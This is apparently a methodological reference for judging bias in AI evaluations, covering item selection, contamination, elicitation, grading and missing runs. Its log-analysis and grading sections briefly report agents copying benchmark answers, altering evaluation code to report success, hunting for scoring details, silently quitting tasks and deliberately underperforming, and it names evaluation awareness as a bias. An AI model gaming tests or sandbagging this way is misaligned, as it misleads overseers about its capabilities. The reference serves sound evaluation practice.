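Assessors should use PROBAST+AI for a medical prediction model, and can start with AQAT:RoB for a human-graded study of medical answers. For other AI evaluations, the table sets out seven bias domains and four applicability domains, which the following sections use. **This working set is this reference's own unvalidated synthesis.** No panel has voted on it, and nobody has measured how well assessors agree when they use it or whether it identifies results that later prove wrong.

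| Type | Domain | What the assessor asks | Closest existing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Item selection | Do the items fairly represent what the evaluators say the test covers? | Question selection in AQAT:RoB |
| Bias | Contamination | Could the model have met the items or their answers in training? | Contamination control in SRB-6 |
| Bias | Elicitation | Did the prompts, tools, budget and attempts suit the kind of result reported? | Budget parity in SRB-6, for comparisons |
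| Bias | Grading | Did the grader count responses correctly, and equally well for each system? | Measurement of the outcome in RoB 2 |
| Bias | Missing runs | Are any runs absent, and could their absence depend on how they went? | Missing outcome data in RoB 2 |
| Bias | Selective reporting | Did the evaluators choose this number after seeing others? | Selection of the reported result in RoB 2 |
| Bias | Evaluation awareness | Could the model have recognised the test and behaved differently? | None in these instruments |
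| Applicability | Tasks | Do the tasks match the target claim in kind, difficulty and mix? | Question source in AQAT:RoB |
| Applicability | Users | Do the people who wrote the requests resemble the intended users? | Participants and data sources in PROBAST+AI |
| Applicability | System and environment | Did the evaluators test the version, tools, safeguards and surroundings in the claim? | None in these instruments |
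| Applicability | Outcome | Does what the grader counts match what the reader wants to know? | Outcome in PROBAST+AI |

Reviewers judge the bias domains by comparing the evaluation with a flawless version of the one the evaluators say they ran, and the applicability domains by comparing it with the target claim. This usually shows which domain a problem belongs in. Suppose a benchmark's designers describe it as a collection of typical repairs to Python programs, but remove every task that an older model could do. Pass rates will understate how well models do on typical Python repairs, so the problem belongs under item selection. If the designers had instead drawn a fair sample of Python repairs, but a bank wanted to know how well a model adds new features to Java programs, the mismatch would belong under tasks.

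Elicitation is harder to place. Paskov and colleagues put strong elicitation under external validity, with good reason, since the right amount of effort depends on who will use the model. In the working set, the elicitation domain covers whether the effort suits the kind of result the evaluators report. If they present a score as the most a model can do, but gave the model one attempt and no tools, the score is probably too low and the result is biased. The system and environment domain covers differences between the set-up tested and the one in use. A score clearly labelled "best of ten attempts" may be free of bias and still apply poorly to shoppers who ask once.

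Evaluation awareness could also count as a problem of applicability, because the result may be accurate for a model that thinks it is being tested. The working set treats it as bias because evaluators usually present a misbehaviour rate as how the model behaves in general, and testing itself causes the error. This domain will probably need the most revision, since none of these instruments has questions an assessor could borrow.

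Funding and sample size have no domains of their own. Assessors should record who paid for an evaluation and who ran it, but judge any resulting choices, such as a lenient grader, in the domains where they occur, as RoB 2 does with funding. Sample size is left out because it affects precision, not bias, although PROBAST+AI has a question on it.

Comparisons need no extra domains, but assessors should answer the bias questions for each system and then consider the difference between them. If the developers spent weeks refining the prompts for their own model and used the default settings for a rival, the comparison can be wrong even though neither score is surprising by itself. The fairness domains in SRB-6 are a useful source of questions about comparisons.

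The signalling questions use the same five answers as RoB 2: "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". Assessors then rate each bias domain as low risk, some concerns, high risk or unclear, and each applicability domain as low concern, some concerns, high concern or unclear. RoB 2 has no "unclear" rating, and the other three instruments have no "some concerns" rating. Including both is worth the added complexity because they call for different responses. "Some concerns" means the assessor has found a moderate problem and can discuss how much it matters, while "unclear" means the assessor needs to write to the evaluators.

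### How well assessors agree

Two assessors can use the same questions and still reach different judgements. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of judgements that match, but this can be high by chance. Suppose each assessor rates 90% of results as low risk and 10% as high risk, at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the results on average.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

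κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

If those two assessors agree on 85% of the results, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17, so their agreement is little better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. These labels are arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how common each rating is, so values from different sets of studies are not strictly comparable.

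Human agreement on RoB 2 is modest. Ye and colleagues cite studies that found kappas in the "fair" range, and the annotators in *ROBOTO2* reached 0.40, the top of that range.

AQAT:RoB did better in its pilot. Four physicians with no training in the tool assessed 16 studies chosen at random from 319, with two physicians independently assessing each study. They agreed on 86.1% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.70. The result is encouraging, but two of the four had taken part in the survey that shaped the tool. Agreement was also originally lower, at 82.8% with a kappa of 0.63. The higher figures come from recalculating agreement on the same assessments after the panel removed the reporting and conflict-of-interest domains.

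Agreement also varied widely between domains, which the overall kappa does not show. The physicians agreed about how researchers had selected the questions in 15 of the 16 studies (93.8%), with a kappa of 0.86. They agreed about which of the model's answers the researchers had graded in only 11 (68.8%), with a kappa of 0.30. Ye and colleagues call that second domain experimental and acknowledge that strong domains can compensate for weak ones in the total.

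The weak result matters for AI evaluations in general, because the number of attempts and the choice among them can change a score a great deal. One plausible cause of the disagreement is that papers omit this information. If a paper doesn't say how many answers the model gave, one assessor may assume there was only one, while another rates the domain unclear. A team using the working set can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand how to treat missing information about attempts. It should also try the questions on a few evaluations first and calculate agreement for each domain separately.

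Teams may consider having a language model do the assessments. Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, tested Claude 2, a model from 2023, on 100 randomised trials that Cochrane reviewers had already assessed with RoB 2. They gave it the text of each trial report and, where available, the protocol or registry entry. Their prompts contained the official guidance but never named RoB 2, to keep the model from recalling answers from the published reviews, which might have been in its training data. They ran each assessment three times and took the most common judgement.

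Claude 2 matched the reviewers' overall judgement in 41% of trials. Weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between "low" and "high" as worse than one between neighbouring ratings, was 0.22. By domain, kappa ranged from 0.10 for selective reporting to 0.31 for missing data. Claude 3, the next version, did not do substantially better.

Eisele-Metzger and colleagues concluded that the model could not replace human assessors. They ran their tests in February 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the results are a poor guide to current models. The comparison would be limited even with a better model, because when human assessors reach only fair agreement with each other, a model that disagrees with one set of published judgements is not necessarily wrong.

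A team that wants to use a current model can test it on evaluations that two people have already assessed independently, and compare its agreement with each person to their agreement with each other. It should also have the model quote the passage behind every answer. A person can then quickly check whether the passage appears in the evaluation's report and whether the passage supports the answer.

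## Judging the test items, contamination and elicitation

Three of the seven bias domains cover what is settled before grading: which items are in the test, whether they appeared in the model's training data, and what tools and budget the model has. For every signalling question in these domains, "yes" points to a lower risk of bias.

### Item selection

Benchmark designers rarely use every item they collect. They drop duplicates, items that won't run and items that seem too easy, and any of these steps can leave a set that no longer represents what they say the test covers. The assessor asks:

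1. Do the designers say where the items came from, and give every rule for keeping or dropping them?
2. Did they choose the items without using models' results?
3. If they did use models' results, did they leave out the models now under test and those models' close relatives?
4. Has anyone checked that the remaining items are solvable?

Designers' descriptions of their benchmarks can be incomplete. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) audited ten widely used benchmarks for tasks such as recommending products and retrieving documents. Five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe.

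Dropping test items is often harmless. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a real problem report and the code from before the repair, and automatic tests check its fix. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, leaves out 16 tasks because they do not run reliably on its computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Leaving them out can raise a model's score by at most 3.2 percentage points, which would happen if the model passed every other task and failed all 16.

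Filtering items by models' results is more worrying. Designers often keep only the items that earlier models failed, because a test that every model passes cannot distinguish between them. Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 candidate items, including 400 that both solve. If the designers keep only the 400 items that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although both solved 60% of the full set.

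Designers usually filter with a panel of models, which makes the distortion smaller. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, designers removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li measured the effect of such rules by drawing random panels from stored results. On BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, a model on a panel of eight scored 4.07 points lower than it would have if an outside model had replaced it on the panel. With 96 models on the panel, the penalty was 0.39 points. On MMLU, the penalty was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

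Rerunning the model with a different prompt does not fully remove the penalty. When Li scored panel members on answers in a prompt format that the filtering had not used, members of eight-model panels still lost 1.24 points. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, that family's models outside the panel also lost about 0.66 points compared with a more varied panel.

These penalties matter most when two scores are close. On the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, 261 of 2,775 pairs of models changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random sets of the same size. Most of these changes were among weak models scoring close to chance. Among models scoring at least 30%, only seven of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range expected by chance. After adding models derived from those on the panel, Li could firmly establish 36 reversals. In all 36, the model that fell behind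 descended from Llama 2, the family that had held four of the eight votes. MMLU-Pro's designers also reviewed the questions after filtering, so the panel may not explain the whole effect.

Keeping only the items that a model fails also raises the share of broken items. Suppose that mistakes make 50 of 1,000 items impossible, and that a model solves 80% of the other 950. It fails 190 sound items and all 50 broken ones, so a test made of its failures would be 21% broken, up from 5%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar case. OpenAI had experienced engineers review the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Those roughly 82 tasks mean that at least 16% of the benchmark was flawed.

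OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI later audited that benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Faulty tests are a grading problem, but an assessor should expect more of them wherever designers have selected tasks for difficulty.

Filtering can also fail to remove multiple-choice questions that models can answer from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered a set of legal questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5% of the same items correctly without seeing the question. A high score from GPT-5.6 on these items would therefore be weak evidence of legal reasoning.

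The usual problem with safety tests is that their designers choose failures they already know about. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (81%) as testing only predefined risks, for example with a fixed list of hostile prompts. A low misbehaviour rate on such a test is weak evidence about failures that nobody thought to include. If the designers present that rate as a measure of general safety, it is probably too low.

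Item selection is at low risk if the designers took every item from a stated source, drew items at random, or dropped some for reasons unrelated to models' performance. It is at high risk if they filtered items with one of the models being compared, or kept items because models failed them and didn't check whether those items were broken. Both practices lower pass rates. Filtering with a large panel of models unrelated to those under test usually deserves "some concerns" at most, if the evaluators describe the score as a result on difficult items.

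### Contamination

Suppose 20% of a test's items leaked into a model's training data, and the model passes 95% of the leaked items and 55% of the clean ones. Its pass rate is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 55% = 63%. If the leaked items are as hard as the others, the model would have scored 55% without the leak, so the leak added 8 points.

That condition can fail, because items that spread widely online may be easier than the rest. If the model would have passed 70% of the leaked items anyway, the correct score is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 55% = 58%, and the leak added 5 points. An assessor who discards the leaked items would then report 55%, which is too low.

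SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented recent case of contamination. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced the parameter.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over 15 turns and with varied prompts. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 could see the original repairs, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed them. The experiment shows that the training data of all three models included some of the tasks, but it can't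 show how much this raised their scores.

Developers have several ways to prevent or detect leaks, and each has gaps. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by the safeguard that fails to stop them.

**Private test sets** keep their items out of training data as long as nobody publishes the items, but a model may still have trained on the material they came from. For example, if the designers of a private genetics test write its questions from published case reports, a model may have learned the answers from those reports.

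**Items newer than the training data** can't have been copied into it, but they may follow a familiar pattern. Angulo and colleagues point to models that do well on newly written word problems and then fail when someone changes the names and numbers. A new item can also ask about an old discovery. For example, a question written this year might ask the model to predict which gene causes a disease. If researchers identified the gene before the training data ended, the model can remember the answer. Outsiders usually have to trust the developer about when the data ended.

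Contamination is also hard to measure by comparing models trained before a benchmark's release with models trained after it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, but for nine of the benchmarks every model was too recent to serve as a clean comparison. A larger set of 69 models included a few clean ones, but they were old and weak, so the researchers could not separate the effect of contamination from that of ability.

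**Rewritten items** test the same skill in different words, so a model that memorised the original wording should do worse on them. Xiao and Cheng checked this method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the original test items were on average 18.7 points more accurate on the original wording than on the rewritten wording, after subtracting the same gap for a clean model. The method flagged 75% of these models and neither of the two models trained only on legitimate practice material.

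Subtracting the clean model's drop in score is essential because rewriting can make items harder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the rewritten items for this reason. Without a clean model for comparison, an assessor would have judged every model contaminated. The method also missed every model that had trained on the rewritten versions. Comparing scores on those versions with scores on newly written items did reveal the contamination.

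Xiao and Cheng also compared rankings of 47 public models on original and rewritten items. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When they added deliberately contaminated models to the ranking for a mathematics test, one fell 17 places on the rewritten items, so the comparison could detect large distortions. A leak that affects all models about equally can therefore distort absolute scores without changing how the models rank. But these were mostly small, older models, and most showed little sign of contamination, so the result doesn't show that current leading models have been equally exposed to any particular test.

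**Searches and statistical detectors** look for signs that test items leaked into the training data. Someone with the training data can search it for the items' text, but *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that paraphrased items escape the search and still raise scores. Statistical detectors measure whether a model is unusually confident on particular items. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues trained a model on half of the questions from each of six benchmarks and checked whether ten detectors could tell the two halves apart. The best detector scored 89%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

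Wang and colleagues then trained the model further by rewarding correct answers, as developers do to improve reasoning. Every detector became less accurate, yet the contaminated model still scored about 5 points higher than one trained the same way without the leak. When the last training step was instead to train an advanced reasoning model on test questions with worked solutions, most detectors performed close to chance. A developer's statement that its detector found no contamination is therefore weak evidence that there was none, especially for a reasoning model.

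A model that can use tools may also find the answers during the test, which Angulo and colleagues call acquired contamination. Assessors can judge it in the same domain as leaks into the training data, because in both cases the model gets the answer without doing the task. Safeguards on the training data can't prevent it, and benchmark designers can't rule it out in advance, because it depends on what each evaluator lets the model access. For example, a coding agent may find the official fix in the project's later history. Epoch AI removes that history and blocks network access.

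The questions for this domain are:

1. Were the items, their answers and the material behind them absent from the training data?
2. Did anyone compare the score with results on rewritten or new items, and allow for differences in difficulty?
3. Did the evaluators prevent the model from looking up answers, and check the records of its runs?
4. In a comparison, did the systems have about the same exposure?

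Reports seldom answer these questions. Angulo and colleagues had two people code 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, and only 5% of these documents fully described a safeguard against direct leaks. They recommend accepting "unknown" as an answer if the evaluators say whether they could not check, did not check or are not allowed to say. An assessor should follow up on "did not check", since evaluators can usually still test the model on rewritten items or read the records.

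The risk of bias from contamination is low if the designers wrote private items from unpublished material and the model had no way to look up answers, or if the score stays about the same on well-matched new items. The risk is high if the model can reproduce the answers, or if its score falls sharply when the items are reworded while the score of a model that has not seen them does not. Leaks raise pass rates, and in a safety test they probably lower the misbehaviour rate, because the model may have learned how to respond to those particular prompts.

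### Elicitation

On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its set-up for SWE-bench Verified, replacing the scaffold (the software that carries out a model's actions and returns the results), the computing environments and the limits on how much text a model may process. When it retested key models, their scores improved significantly. The models had not changed, so the earlier scores had understated what they could do on these tasks. Epoch AI changed several things at once and gives no figure for the gain, so readers cannot tell which change mattered most.

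Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold altered SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* similarly reports that GPT-5.4 models scored higher with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, than with a scaffold that offered only a command line.

Set-up matters less in simpler tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and degrees of randomness on 198 multiple-choice science questions, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was within chance variation. Technical faults can still lower scores on such tests. Some companies that host models returned error messages or cut answers short, and if an evaluator counts these as wrong answers, the score partly reflects the host's faults.

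For elicitation, the assessor asks:

1. Do the evaluators report the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts?
2. Does this set-up suit the kind of result they report?
3. Did they check that few failures came from limits, faults or refusals?
4. In a comparison, did each system get a comparable chance to do well?

Most reports describe their elicitation methods only in part. In the audit by Angulo and colleagues, 92% of documents mentioned elicitation, but only 13% gave full details, meaning an identifiable scaffold and its version, the budget, the number of attempts, and how the evaluators turned several attempts into one result. Among eight leading developers whose 2025 models the Future of Life Institute reviewed, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their elicitation methods for safety evaluations.

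Weak elicitation is most dangerous when evaluators conclude that a model cannot do something, because the model may only have run out of computing budget or lacked a tool that someone can later supply. In tests of multi-step cyberattacks, performance kept rising as models were given more tokens (the word fragments in which they process text), up to 50 million, and each tenfold increase added about the same amount. If a model scored 10% with one million tokens and gained 15 points from each tenfold increase, it would score about 35% with 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at one million might call the model harmless, although a well-funded attacker could pay for more.

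Evaluators can check a finding of "not capable" by increasing the budget and the number of attempts until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, they should report it as a lower bound on the model's capability.

Elicitation has a low risk of bias if the evaluators report the set-up, the set-up suits the result, and few failures have technical causes. The risk is high if they present one attempt with few tools as the most a model can do. Elicitation errors nearly always understate performance. An exception is when evaluators present the best of many attempts as typical performance, which overstates it.

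### What agent logs reveal

An assessor often can't answer the questions about lookups and technical faults from the score alone and needs the log, which records what a system received, did and submitted. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, is the broadest study of such logs so far. They closely read hundreds of public logs from well-known benchmarks for agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions). They grouped the problems they saw into categories, then compared these with published reports from METR, Apollo Research, and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

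Some threats to internal validity inflated scores. Web-browsing agents found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. Coding agents returned fixed outputs that passed the tests, or altered the evaluation code to report success.

Other threats made scores too low. On some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failures, and in one cybersecurity evaluation, installing missing software packages improved performance by 10%. Some models refused tasks or stopped working on them without saying so, and the evaluators counted this as inability. Kirgis and colleagues also list grading errors and deliberate underperformance.

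None of this shows up in the final score, which records only whether each task passed. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, ten of the passes may be copied answers and ten of the failures may be due to a missing tool. These errors cancel out, so the agent gets the same 60% as one that solved 60 tasks without copying and had all the tools it needed.

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that more capable agents failed more often, had two language models examine failed runs, and checked each task by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. For example, the answer key for some tasks required a cancellation that the airline's written policy forbade. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all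 five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models.

The corrected figure may be somewhat too high. The reviewers looked for faults in failed runs, so they would have missed tasks that let an agent pass when it should have failed. Removing only tasks that agents failed also selects tasks by their results, although the reviewers had to find a specific fault in each one. Their judgements were also debatable. An earlier review by Amazon researchers agreed with them on 41 of the 50 tasks, and the two language models flagged 35 and 33 tasks.

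Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks, which some people propose instead of reading logs, isn't enough because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They concede that log analysis has errors and costs, but argue that it is cheaper than running more tests. An assessor can probably answer more questions by reading even a few dozen logs, split between passes and failures, than by reading the published report.

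### Strong elicitation and ordinary use

Critics object that strong elicitation does not resemble ordinary use. Hardly anyone gives a model 50 attempts, millions of tokens and a scaffold that engineers have tuned for weeks, so the resulting score seems to describe conditions customers will never encounter.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. The critics are right about average performance. The furniture shop needs a test with the prompts, tools and single attempt that its customers will get, and a best-of-50 score would badly mislead it. If the claim is about the most a model can do, the ordinary set-up would give a score that is too low.

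Evaluators comparing models also have to choose between using a standard scaffold and tuning one for each model. A standard scaffold keeps the conditions equal, though it may suit one model better than another. Tuning shows more of what each model can do, but differences in the evaluators' effort can then look like differences between models. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, but recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

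Kirgis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to token limits. A tight limit biases a result that evaluators present as a measure of an agent's general ability to carry out cyberattacks. If they present it as a result for one model with one scaffold and one token budget, the limit affects only its applicability.

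## Judging grading, missing runs and selective reporting

Once a system has responded to the test items, the evaluators must decide which responses count as successes, how to handle runs that produced no result, and which numbers to publish. They can go wrong at any of these steps even if the items, the training data and the set-up were sound. As before, a "yes" answer to a signalling question points to a lower risk of bias.

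### Grading

The assessor asks:

1. Did anyone check a sample of the grader's verdicts, including both passes and failures?
2. Do the evaluators report how often the grader is right about good responses and, separately, about bad ones?
3. In a comparison, is the grader about equally accurate for each system?
4. Is the grader unrelated to the systems under test, and out of their reach?

The last question partly concerns tampering. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a July 2026 evaluation had looked for information about how they were scored, so evaluators should keep grading code and answer keys where agents cannot access them.

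**Automatic tests** apply the same standard to every response, but the standard may be wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 30 leading agents had produced patches (proposed code changes) that passed the original tests, and the stricter tests rejected 19.8% of these patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

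Stricter tests can also reject good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS team found 53 tasks where its new tests depended on details of the official repair, and had to revise or remove those tests. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 90 patches for Django, a web framework, and still found errors. Eight of the 60 patches that only the stricter tests had rejected were acceptable, mostly because a test required a detail that was not in the problem report, such as a particular helper name. Three of the 30 patches that had passed both sets of tests failed on inputs that no test covered.

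The original tests contain the same kind of fault. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) relaxed tests that seemed to require unstated details, then regraded patches that had failed them. In one version of the experiment, 72% of the regraded patches passed, but they aren't necessarily all correct, because any weaker test lets more patches through. Scoring code can also have faults. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

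**Model graders** can judge free text, but their accuracy on one task doesn't reliably predict their accuracy on another. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models as graders, using yes-or-no criteria that a program could also check. When the criteria were simple instructions such as "no commas", the models were right 81% to 91% of the time. When they had to judge whether code would pass a given test, they were right 46% to 97% of the time. Qwen 3 235B scored 89% on the first task and 65% on the second.

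Irrelevant features can also sway a model grader. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked models from four open-weight families to choose the better of two responses. Swapping the order of the responses changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. The models were from 2024 and newer ones may be more consistent, but evaluators should still present each pair in both orders.

**Human graders** also disagree. Awuni and colleagues had language researchers compare 400 pairs of responses without knowing which models wrote them. The two researchers whose work met the study's quality rules agreed on only 266 pairs (66.5%), so one person's verdict is an unreliable standard for open-ended answers. Cochrane's rule of using two independent assessors suits this kind of grading too.

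### Correcting a rate for grader errors

If evaluators know how often a grader errs in each direction, they can estimate what the rate would have been with a perfect grader. The method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. It uses four quantities:

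- **q** is the observed rate, the share of responses that the grader counts as passes (or as misbehaviour).
- **p** is the true rate, the share that really are passes (or misbehaviour).
- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the grader counts as such.
- **Specificity** is the share of all other responses that the grader correctly leaves out.

The grader's count includes the true cases it catches and the false ones it lets in, so

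q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity passes 70% of responses. The corrected pass rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75 ≈ 66.7%. The grader inflates the score here because it accepts a fifth of the bad responses and rejects only a twentieth of the good ones. If the true rate were above 80%, the same grader would make the score too low, because it would reject more good responses than it accepted bad ones.

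The correction matters much more for rare misbehaviour. Suppose a grader flags 0.30% of responses as deceptive, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.8%. The corrected rate is (0.003 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.898 ≈ 0.11%. In 100,000 responses, the expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 11 | 111 |
| Not deceptive | 200 | 99,689 | 99,889 |
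| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Two thirds of the flags are false, although the grader is right about 99.8% of honest responses. The corrected rate also depends heavily on the exact specificity, and would be 0.22% at a specificity of 99.9% and zero at 99.7%. Measuring specificity that precisely takes a lot of work. If a team checks 1,000 honest responses and finds two false flags, the true share of honest responses wrongly flagged could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%. It would be easier to read all 300 flagged responses, then check a sample of the rest for missed cases.

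Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model grader that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents handling customers' transactions. If such a grader flags nothing, there may have been no failures, or it may be unable to detect the ones that occurred. Without independent human checks, a reader can't put an upper limit on the true failure rate.

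Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. In the first example, suppose the test had 1,000 responses and people graded 100 good and 100 bad responses to measure the grader's accuracy. The simplest version of the interval runs from about 60% to 73%, while the uncorrected rate has a misleadingly narrow interval of 67% to 73%. If the same people had instead graded 200 randomly chosen test responses, without using the model grader, their interval would have been about as wide as the corrected one. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven model graders was accurate enough to beat this simpler plan on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, though one beat it on an easier benchmark.

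### Graders that treat models differently

The correction assumes that the grader is as accurate on the test responses as it was on the hand-graded ones. This may not hold when evaluators compare two models but measure the grader's accuracy on only one. The example from Chouldechova and colleagues showed that equally safe systems can look different if the grader is more accurate on one than on the other, and correcting both systems' results with the same accuracy figures can make this error worse.

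Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, which have known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader, Mistral Large, gave raw verdicts that made Gemma 3 appear 12.7 points less accurate. After a shared correction, Gemma 3 was estimated to be 33 points less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

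The problem comes from dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. This value was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. Measuring the grader separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better. A different correction method got the direction right but overstated the gap. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the claim when the grader is poor.

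Accuracy is especially likely to differ when a model grades its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. A model may rank its own answer highly because that answer is the best, so to test for favouritism the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

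All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The graders could not see which model had written each answer, and revealing the names reduced the average gap by only 0.09 places, so hiding names is not a remedy. Scores can also miss a bias that appears in rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other graders did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. The study shows that models disagree with other graders about their own work, but doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it does not yet show that the other graders are right.

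Pombal and colleagues checked graders' verdicts on the coding task against the correct answers and found the same tendency in most graders. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. A grader can therefore be accurate overall and still bias a comparison. One plausible explanation for the self-preference is that a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the program misunderstands it again when grading. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, measured against a panel of models.

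Graders also favor responses from other models in their own family. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, no model graded its own text, but graders still gave responses from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other graders did. Pombal and colleagues report that a panel of graders from several families reduces the bias but does not remove it.

Grading is at low risk of bias if the answers are unambiguous and someone has checked the scoring code, or if the evaluators measured the grader's errors on each system's responses and correcting for them would not change the conclusion. The risk is high if known errors are large enough to change the conclusion. It is also usually high if a model compares models from its own family with others and nobody has checked its judgments against human judgments.

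### Missing runs

Some runs end without a verdict because the software crashes, a time limit expires or the company hosting the model returns an error. Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 tasks, 100 crash and the system passes 630 of the other 900. The evaluator could report 630 / 900 = 70%, but this assumes the system would have passed the crashed tasks at the same rate. The rate over all 1,000 tasks would be 63% if the system had failed every crashed task and 73% if it had passed them all. Anyone who knows the three counts can work out these bounds without assuming anything about the crashed tasks.

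Where the true rate probably falls within the bounds depends on why the runs are missing. Long tasks give software more chances to crash and are often harder, so 70% is probably too high in most coding tests. The system being tested also causes some of the crashes. If an agent fills up the disk or submits an empty file, the evaluator should count a failure, because a user would get nothing. If the system caused 60 of the 100 crashes and the host caused the other 40, the bounds narrow to 63% and 67%.

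Bounds are much less reassuring when misbehaviour is rare. If a grader finds nine deceptive responses among 900 and 100 more are missing, the observed rate is 1%, but the rate over all 1,000 could be between 0.9% and 10.9%. Responses could go missing in this way if a safety filter blocks the worst ones before anyone records them.

The questions for this domain are:

1. Do the evaluators say how many runs they started and what happened to each one without a verdict?
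2. Did they decide how to treat such runs before seeing the scores?
3. Are the causes unrelated to how the run would have gone?
4. Does the conclusion hold at both bounds?

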